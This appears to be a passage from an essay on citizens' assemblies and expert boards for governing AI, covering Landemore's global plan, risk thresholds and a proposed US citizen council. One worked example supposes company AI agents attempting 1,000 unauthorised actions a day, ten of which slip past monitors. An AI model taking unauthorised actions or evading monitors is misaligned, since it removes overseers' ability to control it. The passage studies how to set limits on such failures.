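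Her plan of August 2026 therefore has three stages. First, AI systems would consult a very large number of people online and, within months, draft a short statement of what those people want the technology to do and never do. This draft would be available if time ran out before the later stages were finished. Participants would then discuss it online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve, change or replace the statement.

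Landemore would run the first stage through the companies' own chatbots because of their reach. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million. Even if nobody used more than one of them, that would be about 35% of the world, leaving out more than five billion people. Those people have the least chance to influence AI as customers. The software may also distort what participants say. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with a survey of people's values in 88 countries. It found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's and tended to be less diverse than the world's. She accepts that such a consultation would have limited legitimacy, and relies on the later stages to make up for that.

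Carnegie Endowment (2026) is more hopeful about software, arguing that AI summaries could let tens of thousands of people take part while still talking in small groups. That would solve the shortage of seats, but someone would still have to check whether the summaries left out unpopular opinions.

Assembly members, like lay members of a company's board, would depend on an evaluator for the technical facts. If they simply trusted the evaluator, a rival government might learn no more from the assembly than from the evaluator's own report. The assembly would add something if its members could question evaluators from several countries and publish where the evaluators disagreed. Whoever chose the evaluators would have a great deal of influence, so companies and governments would fight over the selection.

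No company or government would have to obey the assembly. Landemore expects a global AI constitution to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. She admits that many countries violate the Declaration daily. Such norms can gain force over decades, which is too slow to affect the next release.

Giving the assembly binding power might make it less acceptable. In 2019, Goldberg asked 167 students at the University of Stuttgart to compare hypothetical forums that differed in size, recruitment and power, after showing them arguments for and against each feature. The students wanted forums to be as representative and inclusive as possible, but with clearly limited, mostly advisory authority. Students in one German city are a poor sample of the world, though they considered the details more carefully than most poll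 respondents. Ireland took a middle course on same-sex marriage and abortion by having a citizens' forum make proposals and voters decide in a referendum, but there is no worldwide electorate to hold such a vote.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the focus on assemblies altogether and argues that researchers should pay more attention to lasting democratic publics and how they shape what people do together. Unlike an assembly, which disbands after its final vote, a trade union or a political movement can punish a company that ignores it.

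Choosing who convenes the assembly may be the hardest of these problems. The companies have the money and the users, but an assembly they ran would look like another company invitation. Landemore wants governments to provide funding and official standing, and the UN to convene the final assembly, so that the companies don't end up owning it. But the UN answers to governments, and the American and Chinese governments could both press it to drop awkward questions. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes a more modest option, in which a funded expert group pays existing citizens' forums to discuss particular AI topics. A standing climate assembly could consider AI's energy use, for example. Spreading the work among forums in many countries would make it harder for any one government to control, though their results might not combine into a single answer.

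### An assembly that sets the limit and a board that applies it

An assembly could influence what companies release by deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable and leaving a small expert board to check each model against that limit. Xiyue's *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) recommends something similar for emergencies. Citizens would set the limits beforehand, so that officials could act quickly and the public would know how far those officials could go.

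In the earlier example, a company's agents attempt 1,000 unauthorised actions a day, and ten get past its monitors. Suppose an assembly spends several weekends hearing from engineers, insurers and people harmed by such failures, and decides that no more than one a day may get through. The board then has the much narrower task of finding out whether the monitors stop at least 99.9% of the attempts, which is a question for specialists.

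The assembly would also have to say how the board should treat uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator's best estimate is 99.9%, but the true figure could be as low as 99.5%. The model just passes on the best estimate, with one failure a day, but fails on the lower figure, with five. How much benefit of the doubt to give the company is a judgement about risk, and the experts will make it themselves if the assembly doesn't.

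Catastrophes are harder to put in these terms. An assembly might limit each model to a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing an accident that kills 50 people. If 20 models each carried that risk, the combined chance would be about 1 in 5,000 a year, or roughly 1% over 50 years. Members who accept the limit for one model might be alarmed by the 1% figure, so they should see both before they vote. They may prefer to set a limit for the whole industry.

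Nobody can measure a risk that small directly. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, a statistician can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and nobody can run trials of a real disaster. The assembly would do better to combine its limit with conditions that a board can check. For instance, it could require that outside specialists have searched the training records, or that the company has shown it can shut the model down within an hour. Experts would have to advise on which conditions reduce the risk, so they would still have some influence over the standard.

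*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) sets out a detailed plan of this kind for the United States. A council of 100 citizens chosen by lot would serve for two years, after three months of training. It would choose three constitutions for AI models from drafts by companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test how models trained on each constitution performed, and could recall the council if new abilities made one inadequate. Companies could ignore the council's choices, but they would lose federal contracts that required one of the three constitutions.

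This lets citizens make a decision with commercial consequences without having to write technical rules. It also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the drafts, since the council can't choose a strict limit that nobody has proposed. The signature route helps, but a group with no money would struggle to collect 100,000 names. All 100 members would be Americans, so the family in Nairobi would still have no say.

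After a release or an accident, citizens could check whether the board had stayed within its limits. Xiyue considers this another suitable task for an assembly, because it involves comparing an institution's actions with norms people already share. The members would need the board's written reasons, including those for any model it approved on the best estimate when the rule called for the cautious one.

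National assemblies could begin this work before a global one exists. If Kenya's assembly set a stricter limit than America's and Kenya's parliament made it law, a company could keep its model out of Kenya, make a safer version for that market, or meet the stricter limit everywhere. Kenya's market alone may be too small to change what a company does, but a group of countries with several hundred million customers would be harder to leave out.
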